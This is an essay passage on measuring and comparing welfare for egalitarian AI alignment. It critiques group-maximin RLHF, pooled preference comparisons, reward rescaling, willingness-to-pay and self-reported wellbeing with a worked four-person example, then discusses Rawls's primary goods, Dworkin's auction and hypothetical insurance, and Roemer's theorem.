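Finding the group with the lowest reward requires reward levels that can be compared across groups. Chakraborty and colleagues describe no step, in the algorithm or the experiments, that puts the groups' rewards on a common scale, so the algorithm compares the fitted numbers directly. Those numbers include constants that come from modelling choices. In the theoretical part of the paper, for instance, a reward is a weighted sum of a response's numerical features. Adding the same amount to one feature of every response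 would not change how either group's rewards compare between responses, but it would shift the two groups' rewards by different amounts, because the groups weight that feature differently.

A mistake of this kind would not show up in the win rates, which measure how often each group prefers the new model to the old one. The win rates are decent evidence that the method stops a majority's preferences from overriding a minority's, at least with two simulated groups whose tastes are sharply opposed, but they do not show that the algorithm helped whichever group was worse off.

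Knowing which group gave each piece of feedback does not remove the difficulty. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback labelled in this way. In its example, half the population gets rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 from options A, B and C, and the other half gets 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons cannot separate the three options, but a planner who keeps the labels and applies maximin or Nash welfare will choose B, the compromise. Yet if we add 1 to the second group's rewards, the options give (1, 1), (1/2, 3/2) and (0, 2), and both rules choose A. The case for B depends on assuming that the two groups' worst options are equally bad for them. This may be a fair assumption about two political parties, but it is a poor one about Dev and someone who has never been deprived.

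### What pooled comparisons lose

Comparisons are only a rough guide for a planner who just wants a high average if nobody records who made which comparison, even though this planner does not need comparable welfare levels. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey the reasons in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a single reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The Borda count depends on how often a response wins and only a little on how much is at stake. A less flexible reward model can even rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

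Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with summaries. There are three equally common types of reader:

| Type | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On average, short and long summaries are each worth 1.33 and medium ones are worth 1. But types A and C slightly prefer a medium summary to a short one, and types B and C slightly prefer it to a long one. The medium summary therefore beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, and the pooled reward ranks it first. The same thing can happen with real opinions. In a Pew Research Center survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked first an answer that was only the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. A modest change in the alternatives it was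 compared with put a different answer first.

Pooling comparisons from different people underweights strong preferences the most. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider an option that gives 70% of people a gain of 1 and the other 30% a large loss. If the loss is 10, the average effect is −2.3, but the pooled chance of choosing the option is still about 51%, so the learned reward favours it. A loss of 100 would barely change that chance, because people who lose 10 already reject the option almost every time.

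Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the reward model to minimise the number of comparisons it gets wrong. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, this recovers the ranking by average utility. In a simulation with artificial personas modelled on real people, who did not have to satisfy the symmetry condition, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The angle between the estimated and the true average preferences, treated as directions in a space of features, fell from 63° to 41°. This is a useful improvement for a small change, but it would not help the 30% in the example, because 51% is still a majority and the new method follows the majority.

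Gölz and colleagues measure how bad such losses can get. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and write β for how closely choices follow utility. At β = 5, a person picks the best possible option over the worst 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

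(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 40% of the available average utility for some population.

For large β, Nash learning from human feedback comes as close to this limit as any method can. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half their comparisons against those of any rival policy. Ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about β if nothing ties the policy to the original model. If the policy must stay close to the original, as it does in practice, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing the pairs to compare. These worst-case results don't predict how a particular system will perform, but they show that the loss comes partly from the data, so a better algorithm could not remove all of it.

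Egalitarian objectives are harder to pursue than average welfare. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. An egalitarian prefers the first, but with one comparison per person, the choices split evenly, as they would if everybody were indifferent. The survey reports results in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of people and how common they are, provided that preferences have a suitable structure. People with strong views tend to answer consistently and indifferent people do not, so a second answer from each person provides information that asking more people once does not. Letting people choose the best of three responses can also work.

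According to Halpern and colleagues, a planner with this information could optimise any welfare function, but this holds only if the model has already put the types on a common scale. Recovering each type's preferences does not determine its constant, so the result of Shirali and colleagues applies again.

### Repairs, tested on the four people

One way to set the zero point for welfare is to measure everyone from the same baseline. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures a person's welfare from a system as their gain over a system that chooses between the options at random. Adding a constant to all of a person's rewards then doesn't change their measured welfare. In the example of the two groups, random choice gives A an average of 3 and B an average of 2. The first policy gives A 2 and B 3, so A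 is 1 below its average and B is 1 above. The second gives A 4 and B 1, so A is 1 above and B is 1 below. Maximin therefore ranks the policies equally, and still does if we add 5 to all of B's rewards.

Maximin's verdict no longer depends on an arbitrary number, but maximin now gives priority to whoever gains least from the system, who may be the best-off person in the population. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the measure to find the system with the highest total welfare, which doesn't depend on the choice of starting point. They also consider adding limits on harm to individuals or groups, for which gains and losses are the relevant quantities.

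Designers usually try to make units comparable across people by rescaling each person's rewards. They can set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, or divide each person's rewards by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary. Theorists who study distortion often make a similar assumption, such as that each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 or add up to 1.

To see what rescaling does to the 1,260 hours, suppose that the four people compare different amounts of help for themselves and that nobody gets any welfare from no hours. A person who gets k units of welfare per hour has a reward of kh for h hours, and their best possible option is all 1,260. Setting that option at 1 gives

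kh / (1,260k) = h / 1,260

Rescaling removes the conversion rate k. Equalising the rescaled reward therefore gives everyone 315 hours, however much welfare they get from them, so a designer who meant to equalise welfare equalises a resource instead. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect if everyone compares the same amounts.

Rescaling also makes the result depend on which options a person has considered. Suppose the system has only asked Dev about amounts up to 630 hours, because he has never had more. It then treats 630 hours, half the total, as his best possible outcome. He therefore needs half as many hours as the others to reach the same fraction of his best outcome, so his share falls to 180 hours.

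Money is a unit that people already share. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The annotators reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than choosing between responses. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out answers with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. In a test with two models that differed on three prompts, training on the amounts favoured the model that the annotator preferred overall in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for choices alone. The amounts contain information about strength of preference that choices alone lack, although the payments were hypothetical.

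This is good evidence about trade-offs within one person's preferences, which is all that Whitfill and Slocum claim, since they treat the goal as satisfying a single developer. It is less useful for comparing people, because their method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much money they have. If it is worth more to the poor, as most economists would expect, poor people will offer less for the same gain in welfare. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. This only puts the data on a common scale when there is one preference to satisfy, but when there are several, it cancels the conversion rates just as before.

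Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of welfare to Ana, Ben and Cleo, and four units to Dev, who is poor. Ana and Ben will pay $1 for an hour of help. Cleo will pay 50 cents because an hour does little for her. Dev will also pay only 50 cents, although an hour gives him two units of welfare. A system that maximised total willingness to pay would give Dev nothing, even though he benefits most, which is the usual objection to measuring welfare this way. A system that equalised each person's total willingness to pay would give him too many hours, as many as Cleo, because it would treat his poverty as if it were an expensive taste.

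The table shows how many hours each person receives under each method if the system equalises the resulting measure. The last two columns give the lowest and highest actual welfare among the four people.

| Measure equalised | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Lowest welfare | Highest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare itself | 280 | 280 | 560 | 140 | 280 | 280 |
| Fitted reward, with Dev's choices twice as noisy | 252 | 252 | 504 | 252 | 252 | 504 |
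| Reward rescaled by range or standard deviation | 315 | 315 | 315 | 315 | 157.5 | 630 |
| Reward rescaled by range, with Dev asked only about amounts up to 630 hours | 360 | 360 | 360 | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Willingness to pay | 210 | 210 | 420 | 420 | 210 | 840 |

In every row, the system's own figures show perfect equality. In the second row, Dev gets 252 hours, the same number he received when the theory of welfare corrected for his deprivation, but here he gets them only because he hesitates. A designer could correct willingness to pay by weighting each person's dollars by how much welfare a dollar gives them. That would work, but finding the weights already requires a way to compare welfare between people.

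### Ratings of one's own life

Self-reports seem to avoid the trouble with constants, because a person who answers 6 out of 10 has given a level. A typical survey question asks how satisfied people are with their lives, from 0 for not at all to 10 for completely. Another, the Cantril ladder, asks them to place themselves between the worst and the best possible life for them. The ladder question therefore includes the rescaling by range, and someone who can imagine only a modest best life may give a high score even at a low level of welfare.

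People may also use the same numbers differently. A simple model of a person's answer is

answerᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢwᵢ

Here aᵢ shifts all of a person's answers up or down and bᵢ stretches them. Like the model for fitted rewards, this one has two unknown numbers for each person, but here researchers can estimate them by asking everyone to rate the same thing, such as a vignette, which is a short description of an invented person's life. Suppose Ana rates two vignettes at 4 and 6, and Ben rates them at 6 and 8. Ben's answers are 2 points higher than Ana's, so if he rates his own life at 7, that corresponds to 5 on Ana's scale.

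The correction matters a great deal for Ben. So far the example has treated his cheerfulness as part of his welfare. If he merely rates his life generously, and an hour of help really gives him half a unit of welfare, the common level falls to 1,260/5.5, or about 229, and his share rises from 280 hours to 458. Vignettes can distinguish these two cases, which a single life-satisfaction score cannot, provided that everyone understands the described lives in the same way and judges their own life by the standard they apply to strangers. Ben might be generous about other people and hard on himself. Vignettes also would not detect Dev's adaptation to deprivation if it has changed how he feels but not how he uses the scale.

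Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, use a wider set of calibration questions, which ought to have the same answer for everybody. In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, they found large differences in how people use scales, which were correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some standard findings about wellbeing but not others. The correlation is the worrying part for an egalitarian system, because errors unrelated to group membership would tend to cancel out when the system compared groups.

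Even if everybody uses the scale in the same way, Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that the answers do not show which of two groups is happier on average, except under conditions that real data are unlikely to meet. The answers give an order, but the distance between neighbouring answers is unknown. Suppose everyone in one group answers 5, while the members of another group answer 2, 6 and 9 in equal numbers. The second group has the higher average, at 5.7. But if a 9 represents only slightly more happiness than a 6, we might relabel it as 6.5, and the second group's average then falls to 4.8. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations that they consider plausible. They also tested whether different groups share a common way of reporting, and consistently rejected that hypothesis.

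One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022) recommend this in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, because relabelling the scale cannot change which of two groups has the higher median. In the example, the medians are 5 and 6 under both labellings. Another reply is to also record how long people take to answer. Liu and Netzer (2023) use these response times in *Happy Times*, since people whose feelings are far from the boundary between two answers tend to respond faster. They reject the conventional statistical assumptions in some cases, but their evidence on the whole supports the qualitative conclusions that researchers draw from those assumptions. Halpern and colleagues mention that response times can also give information about strength of preference in comparisons.

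An egalitarian can reply that Bond and Lang's main argument does not apply to maximin when outcomes are certain, because maximin then requires only that welfare levels be comparable between people. Their finding that groups report differently is more damaging to maximin, because it means that the lowest answer may not come from the worst-off person.

### Predicting the answers

A system that serves millions of people cannot survey all of them every month, so it would have to predict many of their answers. In *Machine Learning in the Prediction of Human Wellbeing*, Oparina and colleagues (2025) used data on more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their tree-based algorithms, which repeatedly split people into groups by their characteristics, predicted wellbeing better than conventional regressions. The most important predictors were largely those that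 earlier researchers had already emphasised, which suggests that ordinary survey data contain no overlooked variable that would make the predictions precise.

Language models can predict a person's self-reported well-being from a written description of that person. *Simulating Human Well-Being with Large Language Models* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) compared four models' estimates with the answers of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models picked up broad patterns, such as the links with income and health, but were less accurate for countries poorly represented in their training data. Newer models may well be more accurate on average, but an egalitarian objective requires them to be more accurate for the people about whom the least has been written, many of whom are poor.

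Even an unbiased prediction causes trouble for a system that looks for the worst-off. Predictions vary less than the answers they predict, because a model that is unsure about someone will guess near the average. Suppose a least-squares model accounts for 30% of the variation in life satisfaction and the average answer is 7. People who would answer 2 then receive an average prediction of

7 + 0.3 × (2 − 7) = 5.5

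The model is right on average across the population, but it places the most miserable people within 1.5 points of the mean, so gaps between people look much smaller than they are. The person with the lowest prediction may just be someone whose unhappiness has an obvious cause in the data. Stretching the predictions to match the spread of real answers would restore the size of the gaps without showing who is worse off. The system could instead survey the people it is least certain about, but they may know that their share of the help depends on their answers.

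## Resources: primary goods, the auction and insurance

A planner who equalises resources does not need to know how satisfied anyone is, so the problem of comparing one person's scale with another's does not arise. If the four people each receive an equal share of the 1,260 hours, the result is:

| Person | Hours | Welfare | Functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| Ben | 315 | 315 | 157.5 |
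| Cleo | 315 | 157.5 | 315 |
| Dev | 315 | 630 | 315 |

Cleo no longer takes hours from the others to satisfy her taste, and Dev's low expectations no longer reduce his share. But Ben still achieves only half as much functioning as each of the other three. Giving everyone equal hours also doesn't settle how to divide several resources among people who want different ones. Rawls's theory has trouble with both problems, and Dworkin designed his to solve them.

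### Primary goods and the index problem

Rawls lists five primary goods, or all-purpose means: rights and liberties, opportunities, the powers that go with offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Roemer and Trannoy (2013) explain in *Equality of opportunity* that, for Rawls, institutions must first secure the fullest civil liberties and then make the level of primary goods held by the worst-off as high as possible. Rawls called the second requirement the difference principle, which is maximin applied to primary goods.

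Rawls thought that a person's welfare is best measured by how far they are fulfilling their plan of life, but he did not want institutions to equalise it, because people choose their own plans and institutions should not judge those choices. Institutions should supply the means fairly, and each person is responsible for what they try to do with them. On this view, Cleo has no grounds for complaint when 315 hours give her half as much welfare as they give Ana.

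Religion provides a better argument for this division of responsibility than the bare claim that people choose their ends. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, imagines a society with sharp religious differences. Everyone has an interest in following their own convictions, which justifies sharing out certain resources fairly, such as protection against discrimination and the freedom to worship and publish. A planner who equalised welfare would also have to compensate people for having acquired an especially onerous or guilt-inducing religion. Scanlon finds this odd, because believers accept such burdens as right and do not regard them as bad luck. His argument does not depend on anyone having chosen their religion.

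Rawls also argued that people would choose the difference principle if they did not know their own talents, social position or plan of life. Roemer and Trannoy reject this argument. They say that if people are responsible for their plans, there is no reason to hide those plans from them, and that only someone extremely averse to risk would care only about the worst position. These objections weaken the case for maximin, but not the case for using primary goods to measure advantage.

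If one person has more of every primary good than another, that person is better off. Otherwise, the planner needs an index, a formula that turns a bundle of goods into a single number, to compare them. Suppose one person has 10 units of income and 2 of the powers of office, and another has 4 and 6. If the planner adds the units, they score 12 and 10, so the second person is worse off. If powers count double, they score 14 and 16, so the first person is worse off. The weights therefore determine which person a planner who follows the difference principle would help.

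According to Roemer and Trannoy, Rawls never solved this problem, and some sceptical economists said that the obvious index was each person's own utility function. That would bring back equality of welfare, because Cleo would then score lower than Ana with the same goods. Scanlon instead looks for interests that people share despite their different preferences, such as those in food, shelter and education. A list of resources is fair if it adequately measures people's ability to advance those interests. People can use this test to argue about what belongs on the list, but it does not produce exact weights, and Scanlon expects the argument to continue.

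Ben's impairment does not appear on Rawls's list, which is part of what Sen meant by fetishism. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Andrew Williams and Otsuka debate whether Dworkin can do better, and Williams begins with Rawls's final reply to Sen. Rawls said his theory does attach importance to some capabilities, those a person needs to be a normal, fully cooperating member of society. He thought that if illness temporarily puts someone below that threshold, society should restore them to it, provided the cost does not endanger other essential spending. Rawls accepted that there is a duty to people with grave and permanent disabilities, but did not know whether his theory could cover them. Williams adds that the threshold is vague. A condition that prevents someone from working clearly puts them below it, but it is much harder to say whether infertility does.

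### Dworkin's auction

In the second part of *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin uses people's own bids to decide how much each good counts. He imagines castaways on a desert island who divide its resources by auction. Each starts with the same number of clamshells to use as money. The auctioneer adjusts the prices and divides the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result has to pass what Dworkin calls the envy test, where envy means a preference rather than an emotion. A division is equal only if nobody would prefer someone else's whole bundle to their own.

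Suppose Mia and Tom have 9 clamshells each and bid for 6 baskets of eggs and 6 bottles of wine. Mia cares more about eggs and ranks a bundle of e baskets and w bottles by e²w. Tom cares more about wine and ranks the same bundle by ew². Mia therefore does best by spending two-thirds of her shells on eggs, and Tom by spending two-thirds of his on wine.

The auctioneer first tries a price of 2 shells for a basket and 1 for a bottle. Mia asks for 3 baskets and 3 bottles, and Tom asks for 1½ baskets and 6 bottles. Together they want 9 bottles but only 4½ baskets, so the auctioneer raises the price of wine and lowers the price of eggs. When both cost 1½ shells, Mia asks for 4 baskets and 2 bottles, Tom asks for 2 baskets and 4 bottles, and everything sells.

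| Bundle | Mia's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's: 4 baskets, 2 bottles | 32 | 16 |
| Tom's: 2 baskets, 4 bottles | 16 | 32 |
| Even split: 3 baskets, 3 bottles | 27 | 27 |

Neither prefers the other's bundle, so the division passes the envy test, and both do better than they would under an even split. The test compares only numbers in the same column, so it requires each person's ranking of the bundles but no comparison between Mia's welfare and Tom's. We could also have predicted the lack of envy without any scores. Both bidders had 9 shells and faced the same prices, so each could have bought the other's bundle but chose not to.

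*Dworkin's Auction* (2018), a set of Pomona College course notes, identifies two aims behind the auction. Shares should suit the people who receive them, so the castaways bid for what they want. Shares should also take account of the people who go without, so the price of a good rises when others want it. A tiny apartment in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming can therefore be equal shares. Louis, who loves ancient claret, must pay for it with his own shells. If claret is scarce and popular, he will get little of it, but he will not envy anyone, because he could have bought what they bought.

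The auction can have more than one outcome. The same notes describe two people with other tastes who also share 6 baskets and 6 bottles. The market clears if the first person gets 4 baskets and 1 bottle and the second gets 2 baskets and 5 bottles. It also clears if the first gets 4 baskets and 2 bottles and the second gets 2 baskets and 4 bottles. The first person would rather have 2 bottles than 1, and the second would rather have 5 than 4, but both outcomes pass the envy test, so it gives no reason to favour either person.

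Varian (1985) points out in *Dworkin on Equality of Resources* that economists had already examined many of Dworkin's ideas, and lists work on envy-free division going back to the 1960s. Economists call the auction's outcome a competitive equilibrium with equal incomes. In *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) defend this outcome against its main rival, the egalitarian rule, for cases where the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts.

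### Whether the auction and the envy test belong together

In *Dworkin's auction*, Heath (2004) argues that Dworkin misunderstood how his own auction works. Dworkin writes as though the auction and the envy test were conceptually connected, which Heath denies. Heath also thinks the auction gives the promised result only under highly idealised conditions, so it does not create a presumption in favour of real markets.

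The example supports him, because an even split passes the envy test without an auction, as do many divisions that favour one person. Suppose we take a fifth of a basket and a fifth of a bottle from Tom and give them to Mia. Tom's score falls from 32 to about 26, but Mia's new bundle would give him only about 20, so he still does not envy her. An auction's result can also fail the test. Suppose the castaways have one boat, which both want more than all the eggs and wine together. Whoever does not get the boat will envy the other, even if the other spends all 9 shells on it.

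A defender of Dworkin can still reply that equal budgets prevent envy if all the goods divide easily and everyone faces the same prices. Equal budgets also explain what is wrong with taking eggs and wine from Tom. Mia ends up with a larger share, because at the auction's prices her new bundle costs 9.6 shells and Tom's costs 8.4. A defender who argues this way treats equal budgets, valued at fair prices, as the main idea and the envy test as a check that a division must pass. The defender also concedes most of what Heath claims about real markets, where people start with very different budgets. In any case, Heath regards the presumption in favour of markets as inessential to resource egalitarianism.

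### Auctioning talent

After the auction, the castaways begin to farm, trade and fall ill. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, explains that Dworkin applies the envy test to whole lives, so a person's bundle includes their work as well as their earnings. If Adrian grows rich by farming from dawn to dusk, Claude envies him only if Claude would accept the work along with the income. Dworkin wanted distribution to be "ambition-sensitive" in this way but not "endowment-sensitive" (quoted in *Liberalism, justice, and markets*, 2000). But if Claude would gladly do the same work and has no talent for farming, he envies Adrian's wealth and talent together, and the division fails the test.

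One possible fix is to include people's labour in the original auction. Suppose the castaways have 100 shells each, and other bidders would pay 80 for the right to direct Adrian's work but only 10 for the right to direct Claude's. If each man buys the right to his own time, Claude has 90 shells left and Adrian has 20. If Adrian would rather write mediocre poetry than farm, he has spent most of his shells on a right that does him little good. Dworkin calls this the slavery of the talented. As Arneson describes it, a taste for owning one's own time is very expensive for talented people and cheap for everyone else.

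That description suggests an objection, which Brown attributes to Stark. Dworkin refuses to subsidise expensive tastes, so why should he protect Adrian's taste for leisure? Brown replies that equal concern for people includes enough liberty to find and pursue what they value, and that this requires a real choice of occupation and decent levels of consumption and leisure. The reply is reasonable but adds a premise about liberty. The envy test provides another reply. Louis could have had anyone else's bundle for the same shells. Adrian could not, because Claude has both his own time and 90 shells to spend, while Adrian could keep his own time only by giving up most of his shells. Adrian therefore envies Claude, so auctioning labour has changed who envies whom without eliminating envy.

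### Hypothetical insurance

Dworkin proposes insurance instead. Losing a bet is a matter of option luck, which does not upset equality if everyone had the same chance to bet. Impairments and lack of talent are usually brute luck, and nobody can insure against an impairment they were born with. Dworkin therefore asks, in three steps, what insurance people would have bought in a fairer market.

1. Imagine that people have equal wealth and know their own values, their attitude to risk and how common each misfortune is, but do not know whether they themselves will suffer it.
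2. Work out how much cover the average person would buy in that position.
3. Collect the premium from everyone through taxes, and pay the benefit to whoever has the misfortune.

Suppose the average person would buy insurance that takes a premium of 30 hours and gives 120 hours to anyone with an impairment. Each of the four people starts with 315 hours and contributes 30. Ben, the only one with an impairment, receives all 120 hours collected.

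| Person | Hours | Welfare | Functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 285 | 285 | 285 |
| Ben | 405 | 405 | 202.5 |
| Cleo | 285 | 142.5 | 285 |
| Dev | 285 | 570 | 285 |

Cleo receives nothing for her taste because she cultivated it and is content to have it. Roemer and Trannoy note that Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that a person would rather not have, so Cleo's position would change if her taste felt like an addiction. Dev gets the same as Ana, which is twice his share under equal welfare. Whether he should get more depends on the period the planner considers. He has no shortage of resources over one month, but over his whole life he has had years of receiving less than his share.

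Hypothetical insurance is attractive partly because it limits what people owe one another, which maximin does not. Williams says the planner can stop spending on the worst-off at the point where people would have found further cover too expensive. People's preferences and the price of each remedy determine that point, so the planner has less need to judge who counts as a normal member of society.

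The Pomona notes raise two worries. The first is that if nobody actually bought the insurance, it is hard to see how it turned brute luck into option luck. The second is that the average policy might pay too little to keep a severely disabled person housed and fed. Dworkin can answer the first by saying that the policy is an estimate of how people would have shared a risk if they had faced it as equals, not a choice that binds anyone. The second worry is more serious, because nothing in the procedure guarantees a minimum.

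### Insuring against low earnings

Dworkin treats lack of talent as the same kind of risk. If premiums were a flat sum, people who insured for a very high income and turned out to have a film star's talents could pay only by working full-time as film stars, so they would again be enslaved by their talents. Dworkin therefore thinks buyers would prefer premiums that take a larger percentage of income as earnings rise. A government that copied this policy would have a fairly steep progressive income tax.

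His rules for payouts are stricter. To keep the policy cheap, the insurer pays the difference between the insured income and what the policyholder could earn, and the policyholder must prove they could not earn more. Brown applies these rules to two people who both insure at the thirtieth percentile of income, which is about enough for a decent life. Jane has the talent to earn at the eightieth percentile. She can take a more interesting job for less money, or work part-time, and her premium falls with her income. John can earn at the thirtieth percentile at most. If he works fewer hours or takes a lower-paid job he likes better, he drops below a decent standard of living and receives nothing, because he could have earned more.

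Brown concludes that Dworkin protects talented people's choice of work but neglects that of the less talented. He thinks buyers with a fuller range of motives would choose a more generous policy. This seems right, since buyers who do not know their talents would want some freedom to choose their work in case they turned out like John. But how much freedom they would get depends on how much they would pay for it.

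### When insurance hurts the person it is meant to help

A more basic objection, which Roemer and Trannoy credit to Roemer's *Equality of Talent* (1985), is that the insurance market can take resources away from disabled people. In an example, Andrea and Bob have the same attitude to risk, but Bob's handicap gives him half as much welfare as Andrea from any amount of wealth. Two souls represent them before they are born. Each soul expects to become Andrea or Bob with equal probability, and can trade wealth it would have as Andrea for wealth it would have as Bob, or the reverse.

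A soul compares the two lives by converting Bob's wealth into the amount that would make Andrea equally well off, which is half as much. Suppose the soul values each outcome by the square root of this converted wealth, which makes it moderately averse to risk. The table shows three ways of dividing 90 units.

| Andrea's and Bob's wealth | Value of being Andrea | Value of being Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
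| 60 and 30 | 7.75 | 3.87 | 5.81 |
| 45 and 45 | 6.71 | 4.74 | 5.73 |
| 30 and 60 | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.48 |

The souls choose the division in the top row, which gives Andrea two-thirds of the wealth. They would like to protect themselves against being Bob, but wealth does only half as much good in Bob's life, and this outweighs their caution. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer work through the market in detail in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice* (2004) and show that Andrea ends up with two-thirds however the wealth was initially divided.

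The same thing can happen to Ben. Suppose each buyer has a one-in-four chance of having his impairment, insurance costs exactly what it pays out on average, and buyers value a level of functioning f in one of the following ways.

| How buyers value functioning | Hours for Ana, Cleo and Dev | Hours for Ben | Ben's functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| √f | 360 | 180 | 90 |
| log f | 315 | 315 | 157.5 |
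| −1/f | 285 | 404 | 202 |
| Only the worst outcome matters | 252 | 504 | 252 |

The buyers in each row of the table are more averse to risk than those in the row above. In the top row they bet against having an impairment, and Ben ends up with half as many hours as the others. In the third row they would choose almost exactly the policy that gave him 405 hours. His functioning would equal everyone else's only if buyers were extremely averse to risk.

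Moreno-Ternero and Roemer doubt one possible defence of Dworkin, that people would be very cautious when their whole lives were at stake. Real people often take risks with their lives, and Moreno-Ternero and Roemer find it unappealing to say that only extremely cautious people are rational. When Roemer put the example to Dworkin at a conference in 1985, Dworkin replied that he would not use the insurance device where it gave a pathological result. Roemer and Trannoy answer that he would need some way to identify such cases in advance. They are right that if we reject the market's result whenever it fails to compensate Bob, we are using some other principle to decide what Bob is owed.

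A better defence of insurance is that many impairments, unlike Bob's, create a fixed extra need. Suppose that Ben needs 120 hours of help a month with washing and dressing, and that each hour beyond that does as much for him as for Ana. Any risk-averse buyer would then choose cover of exactly 120 hours, for a premium of 30 hours. All four people would have 285 hours left after meeting any special needs, and equal functioning. Roemer's example shows that insurance is a poor guide when a misfortune makes every resource less useful, but it does not count against insurance for a fixed extra need.

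### Envy that remains after the payout

Even with 405 hours, Ben would rather have Ana's health and her 285 hours. Michael Otsuka thinks this inequality should trouble anyone who accepts the envy test, because the test covers personal resources such as health as well as external ones. Insurance removes envy only when people can buy full compensation at a reasonable price, and for blindness they often cannot. Otsuka accepts that removing the envy of severely incapacitated people could require "mutually shared misery", but he treats equality as one value among several, so he can say that other values outweigh it. Dworkin cannot say this, because he does not treat equality that way.

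Dworkin answered in 2002 that equality of resources is equality ex ante, in the risks people face, not ex post. Otsuka's counterexample is a horrible mental illness that everybody has the same chance of developing. At first, the only insurance is very expensive and pays for treatment that barely helps. Then someone discovers a miracle cure, and cheap insurance covers it. Otsuka says the discovery surely brings society closer to equality of resources. Dworkin denies this, because people had an equal opportunity to insure both before and after the discovery.

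Williams defends Dworkin by distinguishing judgements about how people ought to distribute what they can control from judgements about whether a state of affairs is just, even if nobody could change it. The discovery may make the world more just in the second sense, but equality of resources is a theory about what people ought to do, and before the discovery there was nothing more they could do. This answers the example, but it means the theory doesn't address whether we should regret natural misfortunes that nobody can remedy.

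Otsuka's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose the castaways receive unequal numbers of clamshells by lottery, with an equal opportunity to insure against a small stock. If ex ante equality is enough, the auction should still be fair, yet Dworkin says it would have no appeal if the castaways started with different amounts of money. A natural reply is that clamshells, unlike eyesight, can be shared out equally without loss. But a government could also share out inherited wealth equally, and Dworkin's proposal, a steep tax based on hypothetical insurance, would still leave some heirs richer than others.

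### Roemer's theorem

Roemer (1986), in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, tries to show that the choice between resources and welfare is an illusion. He states axioms that he takes to be necessary for equalising resources, and proves that the only way of allocating goods that satisfies them across a large range of economies is the one that equalises people's utilities. Scanlon examines four of the axioms, as Roemer stated them in a companion paper.

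- Domain: the method of allocation must work for every economic environment. An environment specifies how many goods there are, how much there is of each and what utility people get from them, but not which goods they are.
- Pareto optimality: the method must not choose a distribution if another would give someone more utility and nobody less.
- Resource monotonicity: if the total amount of resources increases, nobody's utility may fall.
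- Consistency across dimensions, which Roemer calls CONRAD: suppose that, once some goods are in place, each way of dividing the remaining goods has the same effects on utility as it would in a smaller environment without the extra goods. The method must then divide the remaining goods in the same way in both.

CONRAD does the most to erase the difference between tastes and resources. We can redescribe the four people's welfare rates as amounts of a hidden good called contentment. Dev has 2 units of it, Ana and Ben have 1 each, and Cleo has half a unit. Each person's welfare is their contentment multiplied by their hours. All four now have the same utility function and differ only in what they hold, so an egalitarian about resources seems committed to compensating Cleo for her shortage of contentment. But dividing the hours affects utility in the same way under this description as under the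 original, which mentioned only hours. CONRAD therefore requires the same division under both, and Cleo gets extra hours for what we had described as an expensive taste.

Scanlon argues that a resource egalitarian should reject CONRAD because it applies whenever the effects on utility match, whether or not the extra goods are hidden causes of anybody's preferences. For example, someone might want certain crackers only when there is cheese, but this does not make cheese a hidden part of their character. The most natural reason to treat all such cases alike is a belief that utility captures everything that matters for justice, which the resource egalitarian denies.

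A resource egalitarian should reject the domain axiom too, since it forbids the planner to consider which goods are being divided. They also need not accept the other two axioms as Roemer states them, because both measure people's shares by utility. Scanlon rewrites them in terms of the size of bundles. A planner must not choose a distribution if another would give someone a larger bundle and nobody a smaller one, and nobody's bundle may shrink when the total grows. To apply these versions, a planner must know which goods a bundle contains, which the domain axiom rules out.

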